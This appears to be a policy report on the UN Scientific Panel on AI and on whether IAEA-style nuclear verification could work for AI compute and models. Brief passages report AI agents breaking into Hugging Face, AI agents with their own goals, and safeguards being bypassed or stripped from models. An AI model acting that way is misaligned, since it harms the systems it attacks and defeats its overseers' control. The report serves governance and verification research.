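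From April to June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the South, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). About two billion people were still offline. Even where a government provides access, a model may work badly in local languages, and UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Tests developed with native speakers would show officials which systems work well enough in those languages.

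Xinhua also reports the more optimistic conclusion that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". They can avoid some, such as depending on a foreign supplier who can withdraw access. But the July report warned that anyone can remove the safeguards from an openly available model, and that its developer cannot then monitor how people use it. A country that adapts such a model gains control but also takes on some of the developer's safety work, which it may lack the staff to do.

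Boechat's headline presents the Panel as "urging" countries to build their own systems, but UNIN's summary describes several routes and leaves the choice to governments. Journalists and officials often turn a non-prescriptive finding that an option works into a recommendation.

Neither subject was on the July list of possible briefs, which included the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance tools, and AI in courts and financial markets. The list was not meant to be complete, and an actual break-in was a good reason to change plans. But if the panel keeps choosing subjects in response to events and summits, it may keep passing over slower-moving ones such as the environment.

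The next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. A press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) calls it the Panel's first comprehensive report. The members will have had about ten months to write it, instead of three, which is enough time for at least one round of outside review if they choose to hold one.

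The stakes will also be higher. The second Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on priority areas for AI governance, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests they use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass". Governments found it harder to agree on climate reports once those reports fed into the global stocktake. They cannot hold up the Panel's report in the same way, so those that dislike its conclusions may focus on the review of its mandate instead.

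### Two reports with the same lead scientist

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition came out in February, five months before the Panel's report. About 100 experts contributed to it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel. The United States is not among the countries listed. The advisers gave technical feedback, and no government approved the text.

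The two reports differ mainly in scope and authorship. The Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose AI, its risks and how to manage them. The Panel also covers farming, schools, languages and human rights, and its 40 members have to reach broad agreement. As a result, its report covers each risk in less depth. A specialist at a national AI safety institute would learn more from the Safety Report, but the Panel's report may be a better starting point for an official in a country without such an institute.

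The two reports overlap most on the dangers of advanced AI. The Panel cites the Safety Report for several central points, including the "evidence dilemma" and safety's dependence on developers' goodwill. Points made in both reports should not be counted as two independent findings, because the reports often rely on the same studies and one scientist helped lead both teams.

The Panel's repetition of findings from the Safety Report is still useful. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, who include experts from China, Russia, India and the United States. A government that dismissed the Safety Report as the product of a Western summit would find it harder to dismiss similar findings from a UN panel that includes one of its own nationals.

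The Panel's answer to the charge of duplication is less convincing. The FAQ contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" but does not discuss the Safety Report, which is neither. A better answer would be to agree on a division of labour. The annual Safety Report would examine the most advanced systems, and the Panel would draw on it while spending more time on subjects that few others assess. The November brief on capacity fits this division, but the September brief does not, because it covers loss of control, the Safety Report's area of greatest expertise. The Panel could, however, use the September brief to reach world leaders during their week in New York.

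Because Bengio works with both teams, he can keep them from repeating each other's work, but criticism of him also affects both.

### The dispute over the definition of AI

Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, Salvaggio (2026) criticized its definition of AI in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel's members describe AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI sound like something that grew by itself and hides the people who build it.

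He traces the change through earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024, but the Panel left it out again and did not mention objectives at all.

The wording of a definition can affect who gets the blame. Suppose hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men. Officials who think of it as a system that learned from experience may look for the fault in its data, while those who think of it as a product designed to meet an objective are more likely to ask who chose the objective and why nobody tested the result. Salvaggio is right that a definition should prompt both kinds of question, and the Panel could have added "designed by people" without any drawback.

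His claim that the definition undermines much of the report is harder to support. Salvaggio himself quotes a finding that harm comes mainly from design and deployment decisions. Elsewhere the members write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. A legislator who read those chapters could easily identify whom to hold responsible.

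Salvaggio also blames Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he considers useful advertising for the industry. But the OECD had removed "human-defined" almost two years before the Panel existed, so Bengio's influence cannot explain the whole trend. A warning can also be correct even if it is good publicity. The September brief criticizes neglected security and current training methods, which are human choices, and also describes agents with "goals of their own", so the two emphases can fit together.

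### Relying on what developers report

The Panel depends on companies for much of its evidence about the most advanced models. A case study in the preliminary report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found old flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Much of this account draws on material Anthropic published when it announced the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the figures on its own security fixes, so some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic.

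Usage figures also come from the companies. The report takes the number of ChatGPT users from OpenAI and notes that no company publishes figures that allow comparison across services. Economists need better data to tell whether AI has changed employment in a particular country, and the members suggest that developers give national statistical offices more access.

The Panel's members acknowledge that trusted evaluators would need deeper access to examine what happens inside a closed model. The Panel can ask for that access, but resolution 79/325 does not oblige any company to grant it.

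## How the IAEA verifies nuclear commitments

IAEA inspectors have a legal right to the kind of access that the Panel can only request. The IAEA reports that it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states by 30 June 2025. Governments granted this access in stages, and only after failing to agree on a much more ambitious plan.

### Help in exchange for inspection

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that a new UN authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry: uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. The American officials who drafted the plan doubted that inspectors could police plants under national control, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding one under national control would prove a violation.

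The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN that June and added that no country should be able to veto punishments. The United States would keep its bombs until the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, and it was building its own bomb. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

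Eisenhower asked for much less in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. He proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for power, medicine and farming. The 1956 Statute built on this idea and required countries that received the agency's help to accept inspections. A country that built a reactor without that help was not subject to inspections unless it or its supplier had asked for them.

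The IAEA never became the large store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described, because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers. But these countries increasingly asked the agency to inspect what they had sold, which gave its staff practice.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which came into force in 1970, gave the agency most of its present inspection mandate. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including any they produced themselves. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five did not have to accept the same inspections.

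The agency was therefore more than ten years old when it got its main job. The treaty's negotiators could name an organisation that already had inspectors and procedures instead of designing one. The agency's existence made the treaty easier to write but did not cause it. The negotiators had other reasons to sign, above all the fear that many more countries would soon build nuclear bombs.

### From declaration to conclusion

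Safeguards begin when a state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and provides design information for each plant. Under the original rule, the design information was normally due at least 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains. Under the modified rule, it is due as soon as the state decides to build, so a government caught building a plant in secret can no longer say that it was going to declare it later.

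Each plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, recording every delivery, shipment and loss, and the state sends regular reports to the IAEA. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If a seal is broken, someone may have opened the container, so inspectors must measure the contents to find out whether anything is missing.

IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count the containers of nuclear material and weigh some of them. They send samples to a laboratory and measure the radiation from containers selected at random, so the operator cannot know in advance which ones they will choose. They also check that the plant matches the design the state submitted, since an extra pipe could divert material before anyone measures it.

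Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, a technique called environmental sampling. Laboratories can analyse uranium particles too small to see and measure their enrichment level, which is the share of the isotope U-235. If a plant declared to produce uranium enriched to 5% has particles at 60%, its operator needs to explain the discrepancy. The explanation may be innocent, because second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country.

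Finally, analysts in Vienna compare all this with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. They draw a conclusion about each state every year. The JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, summarises the results for 2024:

| Type of agreement | States | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | 137 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75; only declared material in 61; no conclusion for 1 |
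| Full safeguards without the Protocol | 45 | Declared material remained in peaceful use in 31; no conclusion for 14 |
| Voluntary agreements with the five nuclear powers | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful use, apart from permitted withdrawals |
| Agreements covering particular items, with states outside the NPT | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |

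The agency could therefore vouch for all the nuclear material in 75 of these 190 states. For the 61 others in the first row, it had found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, but was still assessing whether these states had any undeclared material or activities. The 15 states without a conclusion have an old form of agreement that limits what inspectors can check and was meant for countries with very little nuclear material.

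### The material balance

Inspectors test an operator's accounts with one equation:

*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 130 kg left, but staff measure 127 kg. The balance is 120 + 300 − 290 − 127 = 3 kg.

Someone may have stolen the 3 kg of plutonium, but it may also be stuck in the pipes as dust, or the scales may have been slightly wrong. Inspectors compare the figure with the plant's expected measurement error. If the combined error is usually about 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable, but if it is usually half a kilogram, they need to investigate. Measurement error can also make the balance negative, as a closing stock of 132 kg would give −2 kg.

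Material can be missing even when the balance is zero. An operator who received 300 kg but recorded only 297 kg could remove the other 3 kg and still balance the books. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements.

The IAEA judges a possible loss against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of U-235. The plutonium threshold is not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg. Because a late discovery may come after a bomb has been built, the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a letter described by the IAEA (2025).

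### Why large plants are hard

At an ordinary power station, fuel arrives in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. Verification is harder at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder, especially reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract its plutonium. A large reprocessing plant may extract 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

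A thief could take even more than that unnoticed. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, while accepting false alarms in 5% of years when nothing is missing, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations. That is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Drawing up the balance monthly helps, because the plant handles only about 667 kg in a month and a 1% error is then 6.7 kg. The same test would detect a loss of about 22 kg in a single month, which is far less than 264 kg but still more than 8 kg. Someone could also take a smaller amount every month. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out and come to about 23 kg over the year. If a badly adjusted instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors add up to the full 80 kg.

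More accurate instruments also help, but even a 0.2% error would be 16 kg of plutonium a year. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and sensors that track the liquid from tank to tank. These can show that nobody could have removed plutonium, even when the accounts are too imprecise to rule out a loss.

Large gaps in nuclear material accounts can occur without theft. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, where staff could not measure it precisely. The operator had to clean out the equipment to recover most of the plutonium.

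### What happens after inspectors find a problem

IAEA inspectors have no police powers. If a guard turns them away, they can only leave and report it. The agency's director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors, which votes on whether a state has broken its agreement. In a resolution, the Board described the agency's part in this as "objective technical reporting" (IAEA, 2025).

Under the Statute, the Board must report non-compliance to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's help, ask for the return of materials and suspend the offender's membership privileges. Harsher measures are left to governments. The Security Council can impose sanctions on all trade or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either step. Individual states can also impose their own sanctions.

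Politics can affect a case at the Board, before it reaches the Security Council. In June 2025 all the governors had the same staff report on Iran, but their votes differed. Nineteen countries voted to find Iran in breach, three voted against and eleven abstained, according to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline. A government may accept the facts and still think a formal finding unwise, so the abstentions do not show that the evidence was weak.

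### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared facilities throughout the 1980s. The inspectors found no diversion of nuclear material. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that the inspectors visited regularly.

The world learned the scale of this programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider access than any ordinary safeguards agreement. They found that Iraq had pursued several ways of enriching uranium and had started a crash programme in 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to make a bomb before inspectors could react.

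Before 1991, the agency had legal authority to look for undeclared material, but in practice its inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. In response, the Board confirmed that inspectors could request special inspections of undeclared sites and required states to provide design information earlier. The agency also began to use environmental sampling.

The largest change was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They still cannot search a whole country at will, but a state with a secret programme has to hide more of its supply chain.

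The Protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Of the 190 states covered by the agency's 2024 results, 45 had full safeguards but not the Protocol.

### North Korea and the right to leave

The agency caught North Korea much earlier. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably produced more than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste.

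In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and, in March, announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

The United States then negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The agency monitored the freeze, which lasted eight years but left unsettled how much plutonium North Korea had already made. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a separate, secret effort to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed. That December North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors.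 It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

IAEA inspectors used a few samples to detect North Korea's false declaration and reported it within a year, but governments could not agree on a response that would make the country comply. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, when sanctions could no longer prevent it from building one.

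Article X of the NPT lets a state leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave with it. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains legally responsible for violations committed before it withdraws, but someone still has to enforce that responsibility.

### Iran before the 2025 attacks

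Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. In 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate fully with an investigation into its undeclared activities, the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

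A 2015 deal between Iran and six powers suspended those sanctions. In return, Iran limited its enrichment, applied the Additional Protocol and accepted extra monitoring, including checks on the workshops that make centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Protocol and the modified rule on design information.

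The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since then, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. That weakens every other check, because a state with spare centrifuges could install them at a small, secret site and would need only a modest amount of uranium that was already highly enriched.

The agency had also found uranium traces at several undeclared sites and received no credible explanation. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, but Iran denies having had one. The traces were central to the Board's finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

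### Iran since the attacks

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, asking Iran for information about its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The stockpile contained up to 265 kg of U-235, or nearly eleven significant quantities, though Iran would need to enrich it further to reach the 90% usually considered weapons grade. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

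Some of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In early 2026, the agency used commercial satellite images to monitor the site and saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried, so it asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused.

Inspectors know even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

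Iran argues that the attacks have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency answers that nothing in the agreement allows a state to suspend it, and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. Physical danger cannot fully explain Iran's refusal. The 2025 attacks left 13 of its declared facilities unaffected, but in the months before June 2026 inspectors reached only the ones at the Bushehr power station. Iran's more serious complaint is that two countries bombed sites it had declared and opened to inspectors. A government that expects more bombing has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

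### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work there a second time. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The 14-paragraph text, reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal. They agreed that, at a minimum, Iran's enriched uranium would be "down-blended" (mixed with less enriched uranium) on site under the agency's supervision. Iran also reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons.

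Andrea Stricker, an analyst at a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, told Fortune (2026) that down-blending is reversible. A country with working centrifuges can indeed enrich the uranium again. Down-blending would still lengthen the time Iran needed to make a bomb. Just as usefully, inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium first.

Another clause, more awkward for the agency, committed the United States to ending sanctions on Iran, including resolutions of the IAEA's own Board, as part of the final deal. The United States has only one of the Board's 35 votes, so it could not have delivered this alone. Had the other governors agreed, two governments would have negotiated away the Board's demands before inspectors had answers to their questions. According to Johnson's *US-Iran deal*, Grossi nevertheless called the memorandum "a sound point of departure" because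 it recognised that the agency was indispensable.

The two sides disagreed about whether inspections would take place. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that on 24 June Grossi told reporters they would, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister wrote that there was "no plan for access" to the bombed sites. Fighting resumed, and on 8 July President Trump said the memorandum "is over". The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026).

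### Referral without agreement

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three countries voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against, and eight abstained. One country could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

The Statute had required the referral since the finding of June 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran further chances to cooperate. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and could politicise a technical matter. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. When the Council met on 27 October,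 Grossi again asked Iran for access.

In 2006 Russia and China voted for sanctions after a similar referral. The Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force in September 2025, but the renewed penalties have not got inspectors back into the sites. By 19 November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without verifying Iran's highly enriched uranium, although it aims to detect a diversion within one month. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr.

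Iran says it will accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic settlement. But in September some of its lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Iran would have to give three months' notice before leaving. Once it left, inspectors, who have been unable to return, would lose the legal right to do so.

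## Whether an inspection agency could work for AI

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is not calling for an AI version of it. In July 2026 he said it was almost impossible to keep track of what is happening with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could pretend to govern all of it together. He would rather agree some common criteria and get minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Someone would still have to check that the companies were honouring those guarantees.

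### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's 2023 proposal was the most ambitious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "superintelligence efforts" would probably need something like an IAEA. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them. The IAEA has no comparable power over whether a country may switch on a reactor. But in *Governance of superintelligence*, the three did not want to stop the technology altogether. They thought that would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail.

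Altman still uses the IAEA comparison, but for a different role. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said the world may need something like the IAEA for international coordination, and especially for responding quickly when circumstances change. He called for regulation and safeguards in general but did not mention inspectors, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). The IAEA's emergency centre would be a closer model for this role than its safeguards department.

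On 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. He said it could resemble the IAEA, and that governments could build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes other countries are setting up. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the White House would welcome global guidelines that included China. China might not welcome American leadership either, which would also set the body apart from the IAEA, since no single country leads that agency.

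Altman said in a *Financial Times* article on 1 July that his US-led forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology. This is close to the IAEA's original bargain. But he also gave aviation safety and international financial rules as models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), and neither relies on foreign inspectors in the way the IAEA does.

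By September OpenAI was discussing limits again. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. Two weeks later Altman told the UN Security Council that common standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). At the same meeting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for systems for states to assess what the most advanced models can do, and for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*).

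Some of the people calling for an international AI body do not sell AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, has wanted an international AI safety body since May 2023, when she chaired The Elders, a group of retired leaders. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* in *Time*. It argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both also backed a 2025 appeal for "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that replicate themselves. The appeal did not propose a legal framework, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has since asked for agreed red lines and "independent verification", according to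 Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*.

These calls share the label "IAEA for AI" but differ in what they would create. A government that supported one might be agreeing to an emergency hotline, a standards group or compulsory audits. Only the 2023 post clearly describes an inspectorate with power over developers.

### What would take the place of uranium

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. An AI inspectorate would need to track something similar, a physical input that a dangerous project could not do without. Developers need chips, data centres and a lot of electricity to train a model, but the finished product is a file of numbers called weights.

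| Possible target | What inspectors could count | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type and location | What the chips are computing, and any smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Large buildings, cooling equipment and network cables | Small sites, and one training run split between several |
| Electricity | How much power a site uses, and when | The purpose, if the operator disguises the pattern |
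| Model weights | Copies that the developer declares | Copies on anyone else's computer |

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and most of those factories belong to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and use serial numbers to track each one to a data centre. Iran's uncounted centrifuges show why it helps to start counting at the factory.

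But chips used in a forbidden training run are still in their racks afterward, in much the same condition as before, whereas plutonium used in a bomb is missing from its store. Inspectors could therefore find every chip present at a company that had broken the rules the previous week. Wiping surfaces with cotton cloths to collect particles would not help them either, because software leaves none.

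Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for, possibly by monitoring their electricity use. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article, cites early results suggesting that patterns of power use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. It proposes testing such methods in working data centres, which is sensible because an operator could obscure the pattern by running other jobs at the same time.

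### From a chip count to a training run

Suppose governments ban any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Inspectors count 100,000 chips at a data centre and want to know what the owner could have trained there in 100 days. They would multiply four numbers:

*operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

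Assume that each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that speed, because it spends some of its time waiting for data. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days.

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶*

That is about a third of the limit. The owner would need 289 days to reach it, or about 289,000 chips to reach it in 100 days. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, those 289,000 chips would draw about 434 megawatts, nearly half the output of a big nuclear reactor. The owner would find that very hard to hide from the local electricity company.

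The estimate depends heavily on the 40%. If the owner's engineers could get the chips to 60%, they would cross the limit in 193 days. Many chips also run faster when they use less precise numbers. To be safe, inspectors would have to assume the fastest plausible rate, so they would question some companies that had done nothing wrong.

The calculation also gives only an upper limit, because the same chips might have been used for those 100 days to answer customers' questions. Counting chips is fairly easy, like counting sealed fuel assemblies at a power station. Accounting for how they were used is harder, more like measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant. In a country with ten million of these chips, records of computing time that were 99% accurate would not rule out a violation, because 1% of a year's computing time equals 100,000 chips running all year, which is more than enough for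 a banned run.

Nobody can simply pool spare minutes on millions of scattered chips to train a model, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which works best when they are close together on fast connections. This makes inspection easier, since inspectors could concentrate on the large clusters and on unusually fast links between sites.

### Which of the IAEA's tools transfer

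Some of the IAEA's methods might be useful even without an AI agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes no position on whether to create one and examines 24 of the IAEA's tools individually. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each tool, both for model development and for computing power, then assessed how technically difficult it would be, whether it would require countries to cooperate, who would want to use it, and whether it could start within a year.

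She rates a database as the most feasible tool. The IAEA's software searches the internet for keywords related to nuclear fuel and updates its database twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility and uses AI to predict how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for the countries they cover, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or company.

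Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report every month instead of every year. AI companies already do something similar when they publish "system cards" describing a model's abilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add incidents, known misuse and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. She expects the threat of legislation would encourage them to do so.

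She gives a low rating to the inventory, the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including memory and cooling systems. The idea is technically sound, but someone would need the legal power to demand the list, which again raises the question of an agency. Many of the IAEA's other tools rely on measuring nuclear material and are harder to adapt to AI. Researchers have suggested tamper-proof chips and cryptographic signatures, which might eventually serve the same purpose for computing as seals on plutonium containers.

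These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, and the easiest tools would probably catch the least. A public database would contain what companies and journalists had already published. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) notes that OpenAI's teams saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. No keyword search would have found those signs. Voluntary reports have a similar weakness, because a company can leave out whatever embarrasses it most.

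Krawec's main advice is to combine the tools, which makes them more useful. A company that submitted a false inventory would also have to make it match the chip manufacturer's sales records, its own electricity bills and perhaps satellite images of its cooling equipment. Krawec recommends an international research programme on AI verification, possibly within an existing organisation such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. The programme could begin before governments agree on any limits and would give future inspectors some tested equipment.

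### Copies and cheaper training

Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a thief steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, counting chips at the developer's data centre will not get them back. This is a strong objection to relying on inspection after a model exists, but a weaker one to inspection during training, when the developer still needs a large cluster and there is nothing to copy yet. Inspectors could also check how well a company protects its weights. OpenAI's 2023 plan included restrictions on levels of security, which would have served this purpose.

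Better algorithms cause a problem that develops more slowly. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match the 10²⁷-operation model with an eighth of the computing. In the earlier example, that would mean about 36,000 chips and 54 megawatts instead of 289,000 chips and 434 megawatts. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips further. Developers can also give a smaller model more time to work on each answer, which improves its results without a larger training run.

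Governments could lower the computing limit as methods improved. But each reduction would require new negotiations and bring more data centres under inspection, including many that did nothing dangerous. The IAEA does not have to keep lowering its plutonium threshold, because the physics of a bomb does not change. A computing limit would give governments some years in which only a few companies needed watching, and they would have to use that time to prepare for wider access.

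### Secrets and soldiers

A company might reasonably fear that an inspector would pass its methods to a competitor. The IAEA has a similar problem with enrichment technology, but an AI model is easier to steal than a centrifuge plant because it fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors could check a limit on computing power by counting chips and reading electricity meters, without seeing the model's weights or the company's code. Testing what a model can do requires more access, though inspectors could run the tests on the company's own machines and take away only the results.

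The inspectors' home countries also matter. The Lowy Institute article argues that a country with leading AI companies might be lenient with its own companies or use an inspection to spy on others, so countries without such companies make better verifiers. It proposes Australia but admits that China would not see an American ally as neutral. Australia has relevant experience because it hosts 21 of the monitoring facilities for the treaty banning nuclear tests. A team from several countries would probably be easier to accept than one from any single country.

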